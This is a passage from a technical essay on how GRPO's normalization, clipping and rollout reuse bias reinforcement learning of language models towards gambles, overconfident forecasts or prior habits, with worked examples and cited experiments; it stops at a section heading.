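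The evidence for such weights is fairly strong where problems are hard. On newly generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per prompt outperformed RLOO with 128, and with 16 it outperformed GRPO with 128. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also reports results for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four tests, and when a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer, it needed up to about 19 times fewer attempts than GRPO.

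MaxRL can still have the problem of shared habits. Its advantages depend only on the pass count and sum to zero, so on one prompt it still discourages an action that passes less often than average. But in the example with two kinds of prompt, its weights for G = 16 are 10.7 on the hard prompts and 1.9 on the middling ones, which gives the gamble +0.79. With groups of eight, the gamble still gets +0.32. MaxRL also puts little extra weight on easy prompts, where safe behaviour does better.

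Whether that is a fault depends on how people will use the model. If someone can draw eight attempts and check them all, the model that always gambles solves 78% of the prompts in the example. The safe model solves 50%, because safe attempts never solve a hard prompt. The logarithmic objective favours gambling because it includes the chance of at least one success in several attempts. For an agent that acts once and whose failures do damage, the ordinary success rate is closer to what matters.

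### Why some developers remove the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. To remove it, the paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which still subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example with two kinds of prompt, this makes the sum negative again at every group size. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, a common practice in reinforcement learning, would also keep the balance within a step, because every prompt would have the same divisor.

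Davis and Recht are less sure that the choice matters. They "do not see a reason to prefer" any transformation over the plain success rate, but they expect the best one to vary by task, and they compare the dispute to arguments over which of the usual error measures to use in classification. That comparison is reasonable for a model that can eventually solve every prompt, but less reassuring when a habit helps on some prompts and hurts on others, because the transformation then determines which prompts the model improves on at the expense of the rest.

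Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, by the length of each answer, and this one can favour a worse gamble even on a single prompt. Suppose a policy divides its attempts equally between two approaches. The gamble passes 30% of the time, taking 500 tokens when it works and 2,000 when it fails. The safe way passes 50% of the time and always takes 1,000 tokens. With the true success rate of 0.4 as the baseline, the average weight on the token where the model chooses its approach, in thousandths, is

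gamble: 0.3 × 0.6/0.5 − 0.7 × 0.4/2 = +0.22

safe way: 0.5 × 0.6/1 − 0.5 × 0.4/1 = +0.10

Training therefore favours the gamble, because its long failures get little weight. The sign argument does not apply here, since the weight now depends on the rollout's own length as well as the number of passes. This bias has no fixed direction either. For example, a quick guess that also passes 30% of the time, and takes 100 tokens whether right or wrong, would get −1.0.

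Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual account of the length bias is too simple because a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum being divided. This is right about the answer as a whole, but the choice of approach occurs only once, so a longer answer does reduce the weight on that choice.

The experiments with Dr. GRPO changed both divisions together, so they do not isolate the effect of the standard deviation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter incorrect answers than one trained with GRPO, while maintaining its reasoning performance. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and found almost identical average accuracy over eight mathematics tests, 34.24% for GRPO and 34.23% for Dr. GRPO. These similar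 averages could still hide differences in how the models behave on hard and middling problems.

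## Dividing by the group's spread when rewards are graded or share one chance event

With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation still leaves the average update on a single prompt favouring actions with a higher mean reward. For this to hold, every reward must be 0 or 1, so that an action's pass rate determines its mean reward, and the rollouts in a group must succeed or fail independently. Many tasks break one of these conditions. A driving program is scored on comfort as well as on avoiding collisions, and several forecasts of the same event all depend on one outcome. In such cases the division can reverse the average update even on one prompt, so that training favours an action with a lower mean reward.

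### A cap on every advantage

Subtracting the mean makes a group's advantages sum to zero, and dividing by the standard deviation makes their squares sum to G. If one rollout has advantage a, the other G − 1 advantages sum to −a. Their squares then add up to at least a²/(G − 1), so

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |a| ≤ √(G − 1)

No advantage can exceed 2.65 in a group of eight or 3.87 in a group of sixteen, however large the reward. A single pass among failures reaches this limit, so a reward of a million among seven zeros gets the same advantage as a reward of 1. Some software calculates the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of the group size G, which makes it slightly larger and lowers the limit to (G − 1)/√G.

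*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound and describes how an outlier affects the rest of its group. As the outlier's reward grows more extreme, the other advantages all approach 1/√(G − 1) in size, with the opposite sign to the outlier's. If one rollout in eight scores −100, the advantages of two others that score 0.9 and 0.1 differ by only about 0.02.

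The cap does little harm when wins and losses are about equally large. In the running example, a win and a loss are equally far from the safe reward of 0.5. In groups of eight with four rollouts of each action, the gamble's average advantage under GRPO is 0.35 below the safe action's, so the difference has the correct sign. The cap causes problems when one result is rare and much larger than the others.

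### A rare disaster and a rare jackpot

Suppose the safe action still gives a reward of 0.5, while a reckless action gives 0.6 in 99 cases out of 100 and −100 in the other. The reckless action's mean reward is −0.406, 0.906 below the safe action's. The values in the table come from GRPO's formula, applied to groups with four safe and four reckless rollouts. The gap is the average advantage of the reckless rollouts minus that of the safe ones.

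| Disasters in the group | Probability | Standard deviation | Gap, mean-centred only | Gap, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.06% | 0.05 | +0.1 | +2.00 |
| 1 | 3.88% | 33.3 | −25.05 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 43.5 | −50.2 | −1.15 |
| Average | | | −0.906 | +1.89 |

Without the division, the average gap equals the true difference between the means, but with it, training favours the reckless action by about 1.9. The reversal happens because the divisor depends on whether a disaster occurred. In a disaster-free group, dividing by 0.05 increases a difference of 0.1 to 2, with every advantage at +1 or −1. In a group with one disaster, dividing by 33 shrinks the disastrous rollout's advantage from −88 to −2.65.

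A harsher penalty would not help, because the disaster's advantage is already at the cap. Changing −100 to −1,000,000 leaves the average gap at 1.89. The update depends instead on how often disasters happen. The reckless action is worse on average when they occur in more than about one in a thousand tries, but in these groups GRPO discourages it only when they occur in at least about a quarter of tries. Increasing the group size corrects this error slowly. With a 1% chance of disaster and an even split between the two actions, a group would need more than 500 rollouts before the average update discouraged the reckless action.

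Reflecting every reward around 0.5 turns the rare disaster into a rare large payout. A gamble that pays 0.4 in 99 cases out of 100 and 101 in the other has a mean 0.906 above the safe action's, yet under GRPO it comes out 1.89 behind. GRPO therefore undervalues rare, enormous payouts even when they justify the gamble, so there is little reason to fear that one will dominate training.

The same effect appears with smaller numbers for the earlier coding agent, whose risky rewrite passes 5% of the time while stopping scores 0. If each failed rewrite incurs a penalty of 0.01, the rewrite is still the better choice, with a mean reward of about 0.04. But about 81% of groups of eight split evenly between rewriting and stopping would contain no pass, and in those groups GRPO would turn the 0.01 penalty into a gap of 2 between the two choices' advantages. Averaged over all evenly split groups, the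 rewrite's advantage would be about 1.5 below that of stopping, so training would discourage the rewrite. Dividing by the spread thus greatly magnifies the effect of a small penalty for a common failure and greatly reduces that of a huge penalty for a rare one.

The hot stove effect also made rare losses look too mild and rare prizes look too unlikely, but only in short runs that had not yet sampled them. Dividing by the group's spread biases the average update, so longer training makes the error worse.

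### Small differences that outweigh large ones

Prompt-level comparisons can lose information even without outliers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of answers, one scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO assigns both groups the advantages −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the quality gap is ten times as large in the first group.

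*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real counterpart of the disaster case in a planner for self-driving cars. The reward combined comfort, progress and respect for speed limits, and fell to zero if the car collided or left the drivable area. After the planner had learned to imitate human drivers, nearly 80% of its groups contained no safety violation, so rewards within those groups differed mainly in things like comfort. GRPO scaled those small differences up to match the difference between a crash and a safe drive. The table gives scores in simulated traffic, where higher is better.

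| Training | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.83 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.65 |
| Imitation, then a fixed divisor | 97.32 | 91.94 | 91.23 |

GRPO improved the planner overall but made it slightly worse at avoiding collisions. Dividing by the same constant for every group raised the collision score by 3.45 points over GRPO but lost most of the extra progress, as one would expect if GRPO had undervalued rare crashes. Changing the divisor also changes the size of the steps, so the scores alone do not prove this explanation. But Tang and colleagues also compared the advantages directly and found that, under GRPO, groups without violations often had larger advantages than groups with violations.

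The stretching can also favour behaviour that avoids all surprise. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure, and a small bonus for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining variation in reward came from the bonus, so dividing by the spread cancelled the bonus's coefficient. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks, though their predictions became almost perfect. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

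Wang computed the standard deviation over all the steps in a group's rollouts, up to 200 steps. That raised the cap on an advantage to about 14, and the largest advantages in these runs were between 7 and 9. The cap can therefore be high even for a small group of rollouts if the software pools their steps.

### One chance event for the whole group

One chance event can also affect every rollout in a group. In Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments, which used a logarithmic reward, every rollout for a yes-or-no question was scored against the same recorded answer. Luck still cancelled out across questions under RLOO and plain mean-centring, but not under GRPO.

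The reason is that GRPO uses a different divisor for each outcome. If p is the true chance of yes, the average advantage of a forecast is approximately

p · (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here r₁ is the forecast's reward if the answer is yes, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and typical standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The terms r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if the answer is no. Without the division by σ₁ and σ₀, the expression would be the forecast's true advantage.

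Suppose the true chance is 70% and the group's forecasts cluster closely around 70%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point gains about 0.014 if the answer is yes and loses about 0.033 if it is no. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain and the loss cancel, so an honest forecast is best. But the spread of the group's rewards grows in proportion to these amounts, so the ratio of σ₀ to σ₁ equals the ratio of the loss to the gain. After the division, a forecast one standard deviation above the group's average gets an advantage of +1 for yes and −1 for no. Its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the forecasts up.

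The push continues past 80% and 90%. As long as the forecasts stay close together, a forecast one standard deviation above the group's mean has an average advantage of 2p − 1, wherever the cluster lies. That is positive whenever yes is more likely than no. Dividing by the spread removes the size of the penalty for a wrong forecast, so training depends only on which answer is more likely. The same calculation holds for the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias for that score in their estimates of the advantages and expected other honest scoring rules to behave the same way.

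They first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. Under GRPO it settled on the lowest, 1%, for every category with a true rate below one half, and on the highest, 99%, for every category with a rate above one half. The second experiment used Qwen3-4B on the gene-forecasting task described earlier. The table gives the calibration errors for both.

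| Training rule | Artificial questions | Gene data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answers 1% or 99% has an expected error of 0.24, so GRPO's result on the artificial questions almost exactly matches what the mechanism would produce. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem. When Bereket and Leskovec counted any forecast above 50% as a yes, all four rules were right about 75% of the time on the artificial questions and 67% to 68% of the time on the gene data.

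The gene result may overstate how overconfident a careful developer's model would become. The reward on separate validation questions began to fall early in the GRPO run, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would end up. A developer watching that reward would probably have stopped sooner, when the model was less overconfident.

They also checked whether other departures from plain REINFORCE could explain the result. On the artificial questions, they took ten updates from each batch of rollouts instead of one and applied either normal or very strict clipping, which limits how far an update can move a probability. GRPO's error stayed at 0.239 throughout, and no other rule's error rose above 0.008. Clipping and repeated updates therefore added no systematic bias on this task.

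Shared luck causes the same problem outside forecasting. Suppose that in the disaster example a single random event decides whether every reckless rollout in a group gets a reward of 0.6 or −100. After dividing by the group's spread, the reckless action scores either 2 above or 2 below the other action. It scores higher 99% of the time, so the average gap is +1.96, regardless of the size of the loss.

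Pass-or-fail rewards also stop protecting the policy from learning losing gambles when all the rollouts in a group share one chance event. Suppose that, on a single prompt, a tool is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state, every rollout in a group meets the same state, and the model cannot see which. The calculation is the same as in the example with two kinds of prompt, where a policy that could not tell hard prompts from middling ones learned a losing gamble in groups of sixteen.

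### Forecasts with several outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis in October 2026 to questions with any number of possible outcomes. If outcome k has true probability q(k), and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the model's scores when k happens, then in large groups GRPO pushes the forecast toward

q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is honest only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome.

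For example, suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the target becomes about 71%, 21% and 7%, which is overconfident. Reversing the standard deviations makes it 26%, 32% and 42%, so the least likely outcome gets the highest forecast. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as sharp as the truth if more likely outcomes always have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise it may be flatter or may favour different outcomes. The target also moves as the policy changes, so the formula gives the direction of the next step, not where training ends.

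In their experiment, dividing by the group's spread made forecasts too sharp. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search news articles and forecast events from a prediction market, with sixteen rollouts per forecast. Runs with the division got steadily worse on both the Brier and the logarithmic score, whichever of the two served as the reward, though the model picked the correct outcome about as often as without the division. The rollouts in a group often found different articles, a case the proof does not cover, but the result agrees with what Bereket and Leskovec found for yes-or-no questions.

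Dividing by the group's spread can also change where training settles when the rewards themselves depend on the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards that include a bonus for an answer unlike the others in its group. With such rewards, subtracting the group's mean is biased even without the division, because each answer affects the rewards that make up its own baseline. In their test, a 9-billion-parameter model chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus the bonus. The table gives the probability of the best option once training settles.

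| Group size | Without the division, by formula | With the division, computed | With the division, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | – |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The division moves the settling point by 0.19 in groups of four, hardly at all in groups of six, and by 0.08 in groups of eight. In this example the shift happens to help because, by the paper's formula, the policy that earns the group the most reward picks the best option about 54% of the time. But when Gao and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the spread of opinions in public surveys, the division raised the error from 0.181 to 0.207 in groups of four. Although these rewards are not gambles, the close match between computed and trained values shows that the division's bias persists in a large network and does not average out during training.

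### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing, as Dr. GRPO does. In the disaster example, this restores the correct gap of −0.906. Raw rewards may have an awkward scale, so some developers divide by a constant instead, as Tang and colleagues did. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* multiplies mean-centred rewards by 6, and reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards than when dividing by the group's spread. A constant does not depend on which attempts were lucky, so it does not change the direction of the average update.

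Dividing by the spread of a whole batch partly fixes the problem. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening models' reasoning, adopted it because dividing by the group's own spread gave too much weight to groups with only one or two correct answers. But the batch's divisor still changes from step to step. If a batch contained 32 groups like those in the disaster example, about 28% of batches would have no disasters, and in those the division would stretch the difference of 0.1 to the full 2. The average gap would still favour the reckless action by about 0.44. Batches usually mix different tasks, and greater ordinary variation in the rewards would shrink this error.

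Another approach separates the task reward from the penalties for safety violations. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that if developers add the two together before the division, the shared divisor changes their relative weights. Raising the penalty for one kind of violation then also changes how much the task reward and every other penalty count. They normalize each part separately and combine the results with adjustable weights. Training raises a penalty's weight while the measured rate of violations exceeds a chosen limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar scheme for models that control robots.

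Separate normalization alone would not fix the disaster example. If the reckless action always earned 0.6 for the task and a disaster counted as one violation, the task part would favour recklessness by 2 in every group. The safety part would oppose recklessness by only 0.03 on average, so the safety part would need about 67 times as much weight. The automatic adjustment can supply that weight only if the limit is strict enough. A policy that is reckless half the time has a disaster in 0.5% of rollouts, so a limit of 1%, which Girgis and colleagues used in a small test environment, would never raise the penalty.

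Li and colleagues address a different problem, in which extreme rewards are errors. Their method compresses each reward's distance from a robust estimate of the group's centre so that it never exceeds a set value κ. This preserves the differences between ordinary answers when a faulty grader returns −100. If the −100 is genuine, compression makes matters worse. With κ = 1, a disaster counts as a loss of about 1, so the reckless action has the higher average reward even before dividing by the group's spread. A developer therefore needs to know whether extreme rewards are errors or real outcomes.

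### Where the division does no harm

The strongest argument for the division comes from tasks with fixed right answers. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division can act as an adaptive step size. When a question has only one correct answer, the slope of the success rate changes slowly if that rate is close to 0 or 1, so larger steps are safe there. The standard deviation is also small there, so dividing by it makes the steps larger. In experiments with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the division beat both no division and a common divisor for all prompts. With 7 billion parameters, the three rules were statistically indistinguishable.

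Their main proof assumes that updates on one prompt do not interfere with other prompts, which excludes the shared habits that let the division favour a losing gamble across prompts. It also assumes a deterministic grader, which excludes the rare disasters and shared chance events whose effects the division can hide.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when another model graded open-ended writing, but made little difference on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards. The paper's explanation is that a model's grades contain random errors, and when several answers are about equally good, the division makes those errors count as much as real differences in quality. In the mathematics problems, rewards differ only when one answer is right and another is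 wrong, so there are no grading errors to enlarge.

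## Reusing old rollouts and clipping the update

The unbiasedness proof assumes that the rollouts come from the same policy that the update changes. Developers often relax this assumption to save time. Generating thousands of answers takes much longer than computing one update from them, so many systems make several updates from each batch. Some also keep generating answers during training, so each answer comes from a version of the model that is a few updates old.

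*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the model generated 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts. The software split these 1,024 rollouts into eight portions and made one update from each. Before the last update, the policy had already changed seven times since it generated the rollouts.

Training systems reweight old rollouts with an importance ratio so that they match the current policy, and use clipping to drop some of them from the update once the policy has moved too far. The ratio gives a gamble the same weight whether it won or lost, but whether clipping drops it depends on the outcome.

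### The importance ratio

The importance ratio of an action is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout:

w(a) = π_new(a) / π_old(a)

If the model gambled half the time when it wrote the rollouts and now gambles 60% of the time, each gamble counts 1.2 times and each safe action 0.8 times. Averaged over the old rollouts, the reweighted REINFORCE update is

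Σ π_old(a) · w(a) · r(a) · ∇ log π_new(a) = Σ π_new(a) · r(a) · ∇ log π_new(a)

The old probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the gradient of the current policy's average reward. Like ∇ log π, the ratio depends only on the action taken, so a gamble's losses still offset its wins.

Reweighting old rollouts works only if the current policy does not depend on the luck in those rollouts. Shao and colleagues' eight portions can meet this condition if no group is split between portions, because each update then uses rollouts that have not yet influenced the policy. A second pass over the same rollouts cannot meet it, because the first pass has already changed the policy in response to their luck.

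### Second passes over the same luck

Suppose a batch contains four gambles and four safe actions. On any pass, the update changes the gamble's logit by

α · π(1 − π) · (average reward of the four gambles − average reward of the four safe actions)

On the first pass, π is fixed, and the difference in brackets averages out to the true difference, which is −0.1 in the running example. By the second pass, π has already risen if the batch was lucky and fallen if it was not. Because the second pass reuses the same wins and losses instead of getting new ones from fresh rollouts, the two factors now depend on the same luck, and the average of their product is generally no longer the correct update.

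Without clipping, enough passes over a batch would make the policy always choose whichever action did better in it, even if the difference was tiny. The table shows the result for a policy that starts by gambling half the time. The safe action always gives 0.5.

| Gamble | Mean | Batches in which it looks better | Batches in which it looks worse | Average probability of gambling after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
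| 1 with probability 0.4, else 0 | 0.4 | 18% | 48% | 35% |
| 1 with probability 0.5, else 0 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| 5 with probability 0.1, else 0 | 0.5 | 34% | 66% | 34% |
| 0.6 with probability 0.9, else −0.4 | 0.5 | 66% | 34% | 66% |

The last three gambles have the same mean as the safe action, so an unbiased rule would leave their average at 50%. Repeated passes instead lower the average for the long shot and raise it for the gamble with rare large losses, because most batches of four contain neither the jackpot nor a large loss. Dividing by the group's spread has a similar effect. Fresh batches would not correct the error, because it is in the average.

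Actual training stops far short of this limit. Bereket and Leskovec updated their forecasting models ten times on each batch, and the models showed no systematic bias from the reuse. The table shows the direction of the error when data is reused heavily, but probably greatly overstates its usual size.

### Ratios for single tokens

The correct ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the product is about 2.7. If each has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and a few rollouts would dominate the update. So PPO and GRPO give each token only its own ratio.

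That ratio corrects for how often the model now takes a risk at a given point in the answer, but not for how often it reaches that point or what it does afterwards. Suppose a risky edit to a program works 40% of the time. The older model could never repair a failed edit, but the current one repairs half of them, so the edit now leads to a pass 70% of the time. In the old rollouts, it led to a pass only 40% of the time. If the careful route passes half the time, training on those rollouts will discourage the edit even though it is now the better choice. If the current model has instead become worse at recovering from failed edits, the success rate estimated from the old rollouts will be too high.

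Another error arises because many developers generate rollouts with one program and train with another, and the two may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. If the generation program gives a risky token a probability of 1.2% and the training program gives it 1%, the token is sampled 20% more often than the ratio assumes. Its wins and losses are both overrepresented by 20%, so the mismatch does not favour the wins, but it stops the baseline from cancelling exactly. The overrepresented token gains probability if rewards are mostly above the baseline and loses probability if they are mostly below it.

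*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that token ratios are more widely spread in older rollouts, and that this spread and clipping together change which tokens dominate the update. The paper's method, which adapts the clipping limits to the spread, improved results for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### How clipping treats wins and losses

PPO introduced clipping to keep the policy close to the one that wrote the rollouts, and GRPO adopted it. With the common range of 0.2, both maximize, for each token,

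min( w · A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where A is the advantage. The function clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) equals w inside the range and the nearest limit outside it. When the minimum is the clipped term and w is outside the range, changing the parameters slightly has no effect on it, so the token gives no update. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From log π to π*, set out the possible cases:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
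|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | update | update | no update |
| Negative | no update | update | update |

Clipping can therefore drop a gamble's wins and keep its losses, or the reverse. In the running example, the gamble's average advantage is −0.05. Once the gamble is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was in the old rollouts, its wins add nothing to the update, and the average falls to −0.6 × 0.45 = −0.27. If it is less than 0.8 times as likely, its losses add nothing, and the average rises to 0.4 × 0.55 = +0.22. Training then makes the gamble more likely even though its average advantage without clipping is negative.

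In both cases the update pulls the policy back towards the one that generated the rollouts. The pull comes from rewards on both sides of the baseline, so it is stronger for a gamble than for a safe action with the same mean. Clipping also reduces the bias from repeated passes, but doesn't change its direction. In the table of fitted batches, clipping would stop the policy at a gambling probability of about 40% or 60%. The average would then be 47% instead of 34% for the long shot, and 53% instead of 66% for the gamble with rare losses.

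The limits are proportional to an action's starting probability. If an action starts at 0.01, its wins stop counting toward the update once its probability reaches 0.012, while for an action that starts at 0.60 the limit is 0.72. Rare actions also reach their limit sooner. In the two-action case, the proportional increase from one win with the same advantage is about six times as large for a 1% action as for a 60% action. If every batch raised an action's probability exactly to its limit, the 1% action would need 22 batches to pass 50%, and the 60% action would need three to pass 99%. Shao and colleagues add that an action with a probability above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

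So clipping limits how suddenly a rare lucky success can become common, which is the case critics describe most often. It gives much less protection when the model already gambles often. Probabilities can also move past the clipping limits, because the update that crosses a limit can overshoot it, and updates on other tokens can change the same probability through shared parameters.

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes its rationale: the usual limit makes likely tokens easy to reinforce but holds down unlikely ones that the model needs for exploration. The higher limit applies equally to discoveries and lucky guesses. With an upper range of 0.28, for example, an action with a probability of 1% could rise to 1.28% in one batch and would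 need 16 batches instead of 22 to pass 50%.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case by removing the upper limit for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model kept more of its rare approaches. Averaged over four mathematics tests and three runs, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the success rate of a single attempt hardly changed, at 38.2% compared with 38.0%.

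Other methods change the update beyond the limits. Fu and colleagues describe CISPO, which sets the weight of every token beyond a limit to that limit, whether its advantage is positive or negative. A gamble's wins and losses then have equal weight again, so its average contribution depends on its mean reward. They object that CISPO can become unstable when a token's probability approaches zero. Their own method makes a reduced update in the two cases where ordinary clipping makes none, which narrows the difference between wins and losses but does not remove it.

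### Random rewards as a test

The cleanest way to test whether training reinforces luck is to assign rewards at random. The software ignores the answer and tosses a coin for each rollout, so every success is luck. Every answer has the same mean reward, so the true gradient is zero and the updates of an unbiased rule average to zero. The test does not compare risky answers with safe ones, because all answers are equally risky.

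Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, using GRPO with rewards assigned by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Accuracy also rose substantially when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one group in each batch of 64 groups would contain a rewarded answer.

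They trace much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 35.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. The Llama and OLMo models they tested had no equally useful habit and mostly gained nothing or got worse.

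Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping bias. Random advantages average zero, so the expected update without clipping is also zero. Clipping leaves a pull towards the old policy, and they argue that its limits, which are proportional to each token's old probability, favour tokens that were already likely. They tested this by switching clipping off, and by changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch supported a single update. Accuracy did not improve robustly in any of the three tests. But these controls are weaker than they first appear, because the runs with clipping switched off were extremely erratic and some did reach high accuracy, while the single-update runs made only an eighth as many updates.

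Oertell, Zhan and colleagues challenged the result in 2025 by comparing training rules. With random rewards, the same Qwen model's accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a related method based on regression. Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a bandit with two equally good arms, GRPO drifted towards the arm that was more likely at the start, but plain REINFORCE did not. These results are good evidence for the standard reply for unbiased rules. They also support the view that GRPO favours what the model was already likely to do, and suggest that the gain in accuracy depended partly on the run.

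### What clipping does to a model's variety

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, so a policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. Park and colleagues show that when one token holds most of the probability, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. A rare token's probability easily rises by more than 20%, and the upper limit then drops the updates from its wins but keeps those from its losses. When its probability falls by more than 20%, the lower limit does the reverse.

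They isolated the effect of each limit by copying a model and its complete training state after one update, then making the next update with neither limit, one of them or both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. The upper limit therefore has the larger effect when the two are equal, and random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. This reduction requires a starting policy that already favors some choices over others. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a model with freshly initialized weights, whose choices are close to uniform.

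In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (December 2025) agreed that clipping lowers entropy but denied that it gives a useful learning signal. They repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and clipping range. In their runs, clipping could reduce accuracy, and switching it off often improved it while entropy rose. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. A distilled Llama model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its updates became too large.

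Their theoretical case against the clipping explanation is less convincing. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this compares average sizes regardless of sign, and with random rewards the unclipped part averages zero. Over n updates, independent noise grows as √n while a bias in a constant direction grows as n, so a bias 17 times smaller than the noise would catch up after about 300 updates. The calculation shows that noise dominates a single update, but it doesn't rule out a gradual drift towards habits the model already has.

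Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards mislabel fewer of their answers. By their formula, if c of the G answers in a group are correct, those answers together lose an average of c(G − c)/G in credit. Accurate rewards would have given them the same amount, so their net credit averages zero however strong the model is. The variance of the net credit is c(G − c)/(4G), which is 1 for eight correct answers in sixteen and 0.44 for fourteen. The lower variance can explain why strong models have steadier runs, but it doesn't by itself explain why they improve.

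### Random rewards that destroy ability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models on either a broad or a narrow set of prompts, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The broad set had 10,000 prompts on mathematics, code and following instructions, and the narrow set had 100 mathematics prompts.

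When a model that had already learned from example answers was trained on the broad set, its entropy jumped at around step 400 and its scores collapsed on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. On the narrow set, its entropy fell slightly and it lost accuracy mostly in mathematics. Its score on school-level word problems dropped from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from about 79% to 77%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, improved when trained on the narrow set. After training on 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, it gained little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

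Clipping is an unlikely cause of the OLMo collapse, because those runs used only fresh rollouts. Accumulated noise seems more likely than the cause Clay and colleagues suggest, which is that rewarding all answers equally pushes the policy towards uniform choices. Equal mean rewards produce no average push in any direction. In Chen and colleagues' simplified model of a choice between two tokens, random updates without clipping raise entropy on average if one token has a probability above about 0.82. This condition usually holds in a trained model. Park and colleagues found that the top token had at least 90% of the probability in 78% of cases before training. The fall in entropy on the narrow set, which Clay and colleagues attribute to repeating the same few prompts, does not fit the noise explanation.

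If accumulated noise did cause the collapse, the problem is the same as in the bandit runs, where luck moved individual runs even though the average update was correct. With real rewards, the gradient can correct this drift where it affects reward, but random rewards provide no signal for correcting it.

### Why the experiments disagree

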